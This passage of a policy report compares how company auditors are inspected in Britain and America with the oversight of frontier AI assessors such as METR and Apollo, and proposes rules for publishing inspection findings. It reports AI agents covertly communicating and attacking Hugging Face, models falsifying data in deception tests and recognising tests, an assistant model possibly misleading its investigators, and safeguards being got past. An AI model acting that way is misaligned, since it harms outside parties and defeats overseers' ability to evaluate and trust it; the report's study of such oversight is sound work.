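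The evidence that inspection improves audits is moderately strong for the United States and inconclusive for Britain. The FRC could resolve much of the uncertainty by giving researchers confidential access to its grades, as the PCAOB did for Aobdia.

### Whether publication adds anything

Inspectors think that publicity matters. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors from regulators in 20 countries, 27% of those regulators' inspection staff. A large majority believed that auditors frequently changed their procedures and quality-control systems in response to feedback. The changes they described ranged from better documentation to the removal of partners. The inspectors said auditors responded because they wanted to avoid enforcement action and criticism in public reports. Some thought that auditors cared more about keeping fees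 low than about improving quality.

These people see first-hand how auditors react to criticism, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they are also judging the effect of their own work. Their answers do not show what would happen without publication, because an auditor who fears both a public report and a fine might respond just as much to the fine alone. DeFond and Lennox also cite evidence that bad inspection results harm auditors' pay and chances of promotion, which would be true whether or not a published report named the firm.

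Comparisons between countries test the effect of publication more directly, since some regulators publish much more than others. The international study by Vanstraelen and her colleagues found links between the disclosure of inspection findings and audit quality, which Amsterdam Business School (2026) describes as "mixed but suggestive". Tache and Neagu (2024), in *The challenges of the EU POB inspections*, report that disclosure affects audit quality, using data they collected by hand from 14 European countries. But a country that publishes inspection results may also have better-funded inspectors, tougher courts or a more inquisitive press, and with so few countries it is hard to separate the effects of these from the effect of publication.

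The studies of clients give some reason to doubt that publication does much to help companies compare results and choose better auditors, which is how regulators usually say it works. If few companies switch, firms face little pressure from clients to improve. Publication could still work through lawsuits, embarrassment or the pride of a firm's partners. Audit quality rose after the PCAOB released quality-control criticisms, which is consistent with this, but it is one result from a small and unusual group of firms.

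Much better tests are possible. The PCAOB could compare firms that only just satisfied it that they had addressed its quality-control criticisms with firms that only just failed to. The two groups would have had similar problems and made similar efforts, but only the criticisms of the firms that failed would have been published, so a later difference in inspection results would be good evidence of the effect of publication. Only the PCAOB and the SEC have the records to do this. In Britain, the FRC is considering separate appendices for six more firms. If it publishes them, researchers could compare those firms' results before and after the change, using the largest firms as a comparison group. But the six firms have so few graded inspections that only a very large effect would be detectable.

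## Who audits frontier AI models, and who checks the auditors

Company auditors work under a legal duty and to common standards, and they know an inspector may later review their files. Auditors of frontier models mostly work by agreement with the developer they assess. The agreement sets how much time they have, what they may see and what they may publish, so these terms vary between assessments.

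### The main assessors and their terms

METR is an American nonprofit that became independent of the Alignment Research Center in December 2023. It studies what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can do unsupervised, and whether developers would notice if the agents misbehaved. In 2026, according to its publications list, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. It also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in each company's system for monitoring its agents.

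Apollo Research tests models for deception, such as hiding information that users or developers would want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines what models can do in cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, and how they behave when they appear to be unsupervised. More specialised firms include Gray Swan, which tests whether attackers can manipulate a model, and Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests.

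A newer body, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), campaigns for independent audits and researches how they should work. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

Four assessments from 2026 show how the terms vary:

| Assessment | Access | Payment | Developer's influence on publication |
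|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on risks from agents inside four AI companies | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used |
| METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 records of agents' work, their messages to each other, and interviews with staff | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | OpenAI could remove non-public information and commented on drafts |
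| Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning on two of them | OpenAI's summary does not say | OpenAI published a summary in its own document |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra | Simulated tasks, with the model's reasoning visible | The UK government funds the institute | OpenAI published a summary in its own document |

The four companies in the first assessment were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each a private report before publishing the joint one.

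METR refuses fees, which avoids the conflict of interest that company auditing has had from the start. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can work without the developers' money, though it still relies on them for models and records that nobody else can supply.

Developers also control the timetable. In April 2026 the UK institute got round OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. This is like a company auditor finding an error in the draft accounts and being unable to check the final ones properly.

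Badly set up assessments can do damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes three incidents, among 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, in which Anthropic's models reached the live systems of outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet. That is Anthropic's own account of a mistake it was involved in, and an independent reviewer would need to examine both parties' records to say who was responsible.

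The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, says that outside assessments can complement a developer's own safety work but not replace it. This is sensible, since a company's auditor does not replace its finance department. But the group describes assessments that its members carry out "where appropriate", and in a voluntary system the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate.

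### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. METR's report on that investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

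Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. Other matters were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned remedies were any good. The report could therefore establish a lot about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

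METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the front of the public version that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they at least know that OpenAI made cuts.

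OpenAI sent comments or cuts on four dates in August. METR says it corrected errors in response and also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The drafts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much the message changed. Kramer had the same difficulty with the PCAOB's reports on the Big Four. Unlike METR, the PCAOB did not publish a dated account of its exchanges with the firms.

#### How complete the evidence was

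The best evidence about the quality of METR's work is its check on whether it had seen enough. By its second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Transcripts are step-by-step records of what agents did and thought. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

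Before that check, METR had offered to go ahead with the incomplete records if it could describe their limits, and OpenAI had accepted, because collecting the rest would take time. After the check, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that METR could understand. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the larger set.

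METR concludes that those agents produced "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. A sample result of 99 out of 100 gives a 95% interval from just under 95% to nearly 100%, so the claim is probably right but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. The categories in METR's breakdown of the 100 messages also add up to 101, possibly because it counted one message twice. Neither point affects the conclusions much, but they matter here because readers can find them, something they can seldom do with a company audit.

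#### What METR admits about its own work

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model missed a large amount of data for an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described other agents' conduct too charitably. METR also could not rule out that the model had lied to it. A company auditor who relied this heavily on the client's own staff to test the client's ledger would have to justify it, though METR could not have covered the material in the time without AI.

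METR ran twelve automated searches across all the transcripts. It did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them, including the search for agents evading security checks. It also says it ran "some other sweeps we no longer recall" on the first visit. An FRC inspector would probably record that as a weakness in documentation.

METR acknowledges pressure on its independence. It relies on good working relationships with developers, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers cannot tell which calls were affected.

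Few audit reports give shareholders nearly as much detail about how the auditor worked. But all of this detail comes from METR itself, and a less candid assessor could have left most of it out without anyone outside OpenAI noticing.

### Apollo's test in a system card

Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe its abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, gives two paragraphs to Apollo's assessment. Apollo tested the model in six artificial settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one of them, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

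The drop from 36 cases in 100 for the older model to 0.17% for the new one is too large to be explained by chance, since the older model's 95% interval is about 27% to 46%. But the new model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short time it had, Apollo believed the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

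Apollo's caveat is more useful than the numbers for judging the value of the test, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it in the card. OpenAI also discloses there that Apollo had to compare the new model's awareness of testing with that of GPT-5.5, because Apollo could not see the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

The summary doesn't explain how Apollo designed the six settings, how it decided which runs counted as falsification, or whether anyone checked those decisions, so readers can't tell from these two paragraphs how careful the assessment was. The same card's summary of the UK institute's work is similarly limited. It gives the institute's main findings and says that follow-up experiments were still under way, so OpenAI released the model before the institute had finished interpreting its results.

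The overview of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers METR's outside testing in one sentence. That sentence reports that the findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from automated AI research, but does not describe what METR did.

An assessor that publishes under its own name can also disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, but METR still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, as with a Part I.A deficiency. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers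 can see how its opinion developed, unlike with its drafts on the OpenAI incident.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. As signed, the law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it sets no standard of competence for those they choose.

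New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal legislation, describes both states' laws as already requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic presents its call for regular work by independent evaluators as going further than those laws. Under its proposal, each frontier developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator.

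The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the Californian law. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the July 2025 version, developers who sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and adequate security for confidential information.

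Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. A test of one model for one risk is also narrower than an audit of the company that built it, and it is open to interpretation whether the code requires anything like an audit. Fortune (2026) reported that some people read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors.

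Suppose a developer gives two inexperienced consultants a day to test its new model. In California, it could truthfully disclose that outside evaluators had been involved. Under the EU code, the consultants should not count as qualified, but the developer would be the first to decide whether they did. It would also have some reason to decide that they did, because looking for a better evaluator could delay the release.

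### Proposals for audits and for approved auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published when AVERI launched, describes what a proper audit would involve. An auditor would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against standards. The audit would cover the developer's whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its information and how it makes safety decisions.

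By this definition, METR's investigation at OpenAI was only part of an audit. METR had deep access to the records of one incident, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Apollo's test was even narrower.

The paper proposes four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 involves limited outside testing with restricted access and roughly matches current practice. Level 4 would be thorough enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Publishing an audit's level would help keep readers from mistaking a three-day test for a full examination. But a level describes what the auditor set out to do, so two auditors could both claim Level 2 and do work of very different quality. Fortune also pointed to the difficulty of finding enough qualified auditors, which could tempt developers and regulators to accept weak ones.

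Some Californian legislators have proposed that the state approve the auditors, which supporters of the idea call independent verification organisations. An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from bodies that did the job badly. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm from the model.

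That protection would give developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. American audit firms abused a similar freedom to choose their peer reviewers. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval would therefore be important. To use it well, the attorney general would need to identify certifiers that did poor work before a model they had certified caused harm, which would require reviewing completed assessments.

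In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined federal legislation based on five principles, including "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators". Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily, and Amodei says a White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry.

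Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems METR met at OpenAI. They would already be inside when an incident happened, so they would not need to negotiate three short visits or start from records the developer had selected. But they might find it harder to criticise people they had worked alongside, perhaps for months. Company auditing deals with a similar risk by rotating partners. The plan to embed evaluators has found little support outside Anthropic so far, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

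### Checks on an assessor's completed work

Published reports cannot show whether anyone reviews these assessors' files in private, but they do show some of the checks that took place. In METR's investigation, the best documented check by another party came from OpenAI, which repeated METR's sampling exercise with more messages and got a more precise answer. The check was useful, and OpenAI acted on the result even though doing so exposed more of its agents' behaviour. But OpenAI was also the subject of the report, and a developer has much more reason to point out mistakes that make it look worse than mistakes that make it look better.

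Assessors also report on themselves. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information, but a developer deciding whether to share its records would want someone else to confirm this. Security is part of competence for an organisation that handles developers' secrets, and the EU code treats it that way.

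An inspection like the FRC's would start from a conclusion and work back to the evidence. For example, METR's figure of about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face comes from an AI model that sorted the transcripts. An inspector could take 50 transcripts that the model counted as part of the attack and 50 that it didn't, have experienced people read the relevant parts, and check how often they agreed with the model. The inspector could also compare METR's August drafts with the final report and ask the team to justify each change that made OpenAI look better.

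FRC inspectors can do this kind of work because the audit firm keeps its own file. METR's team analysed the transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and after the first visit the team received its own partly written draft and supporting material from OpenAI. OpenAI, the company METR was investigating, therefore appears to hold much of the evidence behind the report, and an inspector would probably need its permission to see it.

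## Which findings about an AI auditor should be public

Nobody yet appears to inspect the finished work of frontier-model auditors the way the FRC and the PCAOB inspect company audits, though there will soon be more of that work to inspect. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Illinois will legally require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

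The White House accord does not define who may carry out assessments or what independence requires. Desai argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the accord does leave this gap. An inspector could find out which assessments were sound, and would then have to decide whom to tell.

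### Proposals for a body to oversee AI auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, drew on the PCAOB's record to propose an audit oversight board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would set the scope and standards of audits, decide whether auditors must rotate between clients or may sell them other services, and discipline those who broke the rules. They also proposed a register of audit results, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants. They cited the American 12-month rule as an example of "restricted transparency", but described it as covering deficiencies in general, when it covers only quality-control criticisms.

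Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors", a private nonprofit whose standards governments would approve. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and could pay more than a government agency to attract staff. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, and much of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that neither those industries nor any one government could easily control it. The body might test an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They suggest that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors until such a body exists. Money from developers would bring back some of the conflict of interest the assessments were meant to expose.

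Most other plans focus on who may be an auditor. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from selling covered audits. People will be able to report misconduct, and a state agency can investigate and remove an auditor. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The final digest mentions such a ban only while the auditor is working on the audit.

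Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, proposes that bodies overseeing AI assurers keep public registers, organise peer review and publish disciplinary outcomes. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, and California's SB 813 now asks officials to convene groups to draft standards, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised on several of these bills.

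A register would not reveal that a registered auditor had tested the wrong version of a model. These proposals also cover publishing audits of developers in much more detail than publishing inspections of auditors. No country has tried any of the three arrangements below on AI auditors, so what follows is inferred from company auditing, except where a source is cited.

### The best case for each arrangement

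A British-style inspector would publish each auditor's grades by name, along with its main criticisms of the auditor's quality system, and keep its reports on individual audits private. Developers will quote auditors' conclusions as evidence that their models are safe, and published grades would help readers decide how much to trust those conclusions. Grades could also help an auditor negotiate. If a developer refuses to hand over its logs, the auditor can reply that it would receive a low public grade for accepting the refusal. METR could not make this argument when it negotiated with OpenAI.

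An American-style inspector would publish deficiencies in individual audits without naming the client. It would withhold criticisms of the auditor's procedures for 12 months, then publish them only if the auditor hadn't fixed the problems. The case for this is stronger for AI than for accountancy. AI auditors are still inventing their methods and will get some wrong. A small nonprofit auditor could lose its donors over a fault it could fix in a few weeks, and it would probably be franker with inspectors if the faults it fixed stayed private.

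A third kind of inspector would send its full report to the audited developer, the responsible government agencies and the developer's insurers, and publish a short version. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of developers. The company's board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirmed was fair. Their proposal doesn't cover inspections of auditors or include insurers. The main advantage of this approach is that everyone who gets the full report can act on it. The developer can order new tests, an agency can stop relying on the audit, and an insurer can raise its price or refuse cover. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information for others to act on, and the same is true of inspections.

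### One seriously deficient audit

Suppose four auditors, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each carry out three audits a year, and inspectors review two of each auditor's three. Cedar audits the developers Kestrel, Merlin and Osprey, and the inspectors review the Kestrel and Merlin audits.

Cedar had concluded that Kestrel's safeguards reliably stopped its model from helping people break into computer networks. Kestrel changed the safeguards shortly before release. It told Cedar the changes were minor, and Cedar did not test again. The inspectors give this audit their lowest grade. They trace the failure to Cedar's procedures, which don't require staff to check that the version they tested is the version released. The other seven audits they review are good.

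Cedar therefore has one good result out of two. The Wilson formula, used earlier for the FRC's results, gives a 95% interval of

[0.5 + 0.96 ± 1.96 × √(0.125 + 0.240)] ÷ 2.92

or about 9% to 91%. Cedar may do nearly all its audits well or nearly all of them badly. The other three auditors have two good results out of two, and the interval for each runs from 34% to 100%, so the figures do not show that any of them is better than Cedar.

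More inspections would not help much. If inspectors had also inspected the Osprey audit and found it good, they would have covered every audit Cedar did that year, but the interval for its work in general would still run from 21% to 94%. At two inspections a year, it would take ten years to inspect 20 of Cedar's audits, the number the FRC inspects at a Big Four firm in one year, and Cedar's staff and methods would probably have changed completely by then.

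A ranking would also make some auditors look worse than others in most years, even if all were equally good. If all four auditors do nine good audits in ten, at least one of the eight inspected audits will be deficient in 57% of years. The auditor responsible will have a published score of 50% or lower, while its rivals have 100%. If one of these firms does a single bad audit, inspectors who choose audits at random will miss it one time in three.

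The percentage is nearly useless, but the finding about Kestrel is not. It establishes that nobody independent tested the safeguards on a model that people are using. Here is what each arrangement would tell people, if one body inspects auditors and a separate agency regulates developers:

| Arrangement | The public | Kestrel | The developers' regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grades | One of Cedar's two inspected audits had a positive result and one got the lowest grade. Cedar's procedures did not ensure that it tested the released version. | The full report on its own audit, with the grade | Only the public version, unless the law lets the inspector share more |
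| Secrecy for repaired faults | One of Cedar's two inspected audits had too little evidence, because Cedar did not test safeguards after a change. The gap in its procedures stays secret for at least a year. | Only the public version, unless Cedar chooses to tell it more | The full report, including the gap in procedures |
| Full reports to a few readers | Inspectors reviewed two of Cedar's audits and found one seriously deficient. | The full report | The full report, which Kestrel's insurers also get |

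Osprey needs the information about Cedar's procedures as much as Kestrel does. Inspectors did not look at Osprey's audit, but Cedar followed the same procedures in it and may have made the same mistake. Under the British arrangement, Osprey could learn of the gap from the published criticisms. The American arrangement would keep that information from Osprey, perhaps permanently. The third arrangement would too, unless the inspector sent its criticisms to all of Cedar's clients.

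### Why hiding the client's name may fail

Leaving out the audited company's name hides its identity when the audit firm has hundreds of clients, but Cedar has only three. A reader who knew nothing else would have a one in three chance of guessing that the bad audit was Kestrel's. If the inspector also published a list of inspected audits, as the FRC does, that chance would rise to one in two. Merlin, a competitor of Kestrel, could be certain, because it would know that its own audit got a good grade and that the only other inspected Cedar audit did not.

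Readers will often know who audits each developer. Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted audit report signed by the lead auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The public tracker that Brundage and colleagues propose would list each company's lead auditor. Some developers now disclose less. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessor.

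The FRC gave up on anonymised reports because removing every identifying detail left nothing useful to read. Anonymity would be even harder to preserve here, since the words "safeguards against network attacks" might be enough to identify Kestrel. If readers are going to guess, naming Kestrel would be fairer than leaving Merlin and Osprey under suspicion. But Kestrel's reputation would then suffer for its auditor's mistake, and Kestrel would have a reason to fight the finding. The notice would have to explain that inspectors had criticised Cedar's evidence, and say whether a new test had confirmed Cedar's conclusion.

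Having few auditors also makes it harder to punish one. Removing Cedar would cut the capacity to audit frontier models by a quarter. The FRC faced a milder version of this problem with BDO.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publishing what inspectors find about an AI audit could help someone commit a crime, whereas findings about a company audit can reveal commercial secrets. If the inspectors had found that Cedar missed a specific way past Kestrel's safeguards, publishing that finding would show attackers how to get past them. Even reporting only that nobody tested the safeguards would suggest to attackers where to look.

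This undermines the American rule where it seems most useful. The inspector should not publish an unrepaired way round the safeguards, because attackers could use it to harm other people. Cedar and Kestrel would know this, so the threat of publication would put little pressure on them. The threat would still work for findings that are embarrassing but harmless to disclose, such as the gap in Cedar's procedures.

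Most inspection findings are probably harmless to publish, because inspectors ask whether the auditor had enough evidence. For example, "Cedar tested an earlier version" can be published without describing any weakness in the model. Who decides what to remove therefore matters a good deal. In Illinois, the developer decides, and it may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the government may see no more than the public does.

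The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. An inspector allowed to read it could check whether the redactions were justified. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes about redactions, until a standard-setting body can settle them. Either would be better than leaving the decision to the developer, which has the most reason to hide unfavourable findings.

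### A year is a long time for a model

A company's accounts for 2024 don't change while inspectors review the audit, but an AI model may. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by September.

At the FRC's pace, the public would learn about the Kestrel audit more than a year after Cedar finished it, and Kestrel might have replaced the model by then. Under the American rule, the public would wait even longer to read criticism of Cedar's procedures. If the delays were as long as those in the PCAOB's February 2025 release, Cedar would complete another seven to nine audits before the criticism was published, and all of them might have the same gap.

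Findings about a model lose their value sooner than findings about an auditor's procedures, which stay useful until the procedures change. An inspector should therefore report on a deficient audit within weeks, even if the wider review of the auditor takes longer. METR's investigation at OpenAI took four weeks from agreement to publication, which is some evidence that this is feasible, since inspecting an audit should usually be less work than doing one. However, an inspector whose finding could end an auditor's business would have to give the auditor time to reply.

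Some assurance firms are already adapting to how quickly AI systems change. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, in which technical testers re-examine AI agents every quarter. Brundage and colleagues would go further and attach conditions to each audit conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings. If the developer changed them materially, the conclusion would lapse until an auditor had reviewed it. Under that system, Kestrel's late change would have suspended Cedar's conclusion automatically. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

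### What a grade would measure

FRC inspectors can compare an audit with the detailed standards the auditor had to follow. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", in Skadden's summary, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. Building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know also remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

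Some of the planned questions also have no agreed answer. A federal discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would task licensed auditors with assessing whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which it defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful auditors could disagree about the same model, and an inspector could not fairly mark either down for it.

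Inspectors could still judge how the auditor reached its answers by checking whether it tested the released version, kept complete records, and had a good reason for any changes that softened its draft. A grade limited to these questions would measure the quality of the evidence, as an FRC grade does. It would not show whether the model was safe, but many readers would assume that it did.

Even simple inspections produce inconsistent results. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent. Another study found that restaurant grades in ten places were inflated and inconsistent, and that grading diverted inspectors from more serious hazards. The evidence is mixed on whether publishing food inspection results improves compliance.

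An inspector of AI auditors should therefore measure how consistently it grades before it publishes grades, by having two teams grade the same audits separately. Repeating whole audits would be a stronger test, but it would be difficult because the developer would have to grant access again and the model might have changed. One of Cedar's three competitors would also probably do the work, and it would have the same reasons to be lenient as the old American peer reviewers.

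Supporters of AI audits sometimes overstate how well financial auditing works. The Transparency Coalition writes that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen, but KPMG's British firm survived its fine over the false Carillion documents. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, noting that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud and that the public expects more from them than auditors promise.

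AI auditors also face a difficulty that financial auditors do not, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. This is why Apollo would not draw conclusions from GPT-6 Astra's low rates of deception. Even if an inspector confirmed that an auditor had tested for this as well as anyone could, the audit might still be wrong.

### Auditors who need the developer's goodwill

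Brundage and colleagues list auditors' dependence on "company goodwill" among the main weaknesses of current practice. Many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. If Cedar's three clients pay equal fees, each provides a third of its audit income. Other professions typically limit a single client's share to 10% or 15%.

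Some AI auditors depend on developers more than others. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents, said that losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence. The Illinois law addresses some of the financial pressure. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. An auditor could still worry about whether the developer will hire it again.

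Published grades might make this worse. Some developers may want an auditor who asks few questions, and a low grade would help them find one. Regulators hope clients will leave auditors who get poor results, but Raji and colleagues report that car owners tend to choose lenient emissions testers and avoid those that fail their cars. Grades would push developers towards better auditors only if someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, refused to accept audits from weak ones.

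Disclosure rules don't remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own auditors. In a two-year randomised trial cited by Raji and colleagues, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the companies they audited. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accrediting body should choose AI auditors, or a central fund should pay them. Either reform would strengthen the argument for publishing grades, because developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

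### People who never chose the auditor

A company's shareholders vote on who audits it and can sell their shares if they distrust the auditor. Hugging Face had no say in who assessed OpenAI's agents before those agents attacked it. If someone used Kestrel's model to break into a hospital's network, the patients would not be Kestrel's customers and would probably never have heard of Cedar.

Sending full reports only to developers, governments and insurers leaves these people dependent on those three groups. Kestrel may prefer to keep quiet. An insurer cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI, and think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Government officials may act well, but outsiders could not check their decisions.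 The dispute over the PCAOB's August 2026 results shows how quickly that can damage confidence when the officials change.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This would clearly happen if an inspector found an audit worthless, the finding went unpublished, and the developer kept quoting the audit. At a minimum, the public should learn when an inspector finds that a published safety conclusion lacked support.

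### A possible division of findings

An inspector could combine the three arrangements. The division below is inferred from the British and American cases and the differences just described. Nobody has tested it, and the deadlines are only examples.

| Finding | Auditor, audited developer and regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| A seriously deficient audit | Full report at once | Within about 30 days, the names of the auditor and developer, the conclusion affected and the reason in a sentence or two |
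| Results of other inspected audits | Full report on each | A description in words each year, with counts but no percentages or ranking |
| Criticisms of the auditor's procedures | Full criticisms at once, also to the auditor's other clients | After about 60 days, with the auditor's account of what it has changed |
| Details that could help an attacker | Only to those who need them for repairs | Nothing until the developer has fixed the weakness or withdrawn every affected model, but a statement that the inspector has withheld something |
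| Disciplinary decisions | Full decision | Full decision, except for dangerous details |

The inspector, not the developer, would decide what counted as dangerous. Each year, the inspector would also publish how many findings it had withheld and how many it had dropped or softened after an auditor or developer objected.

The 60-day period keeps part of the American idea, since an auditor that acts quickly can report the repair alongside the criticism. But it drops the promise of permanent secrecy, so auditors might be less frank. That risk seems acceptable when a fault in one auditor's procedures could affect a quarter of all frontier audits. If auditors were less frank, inspectors would need the power to demand their files, including evidence that the developer holds.

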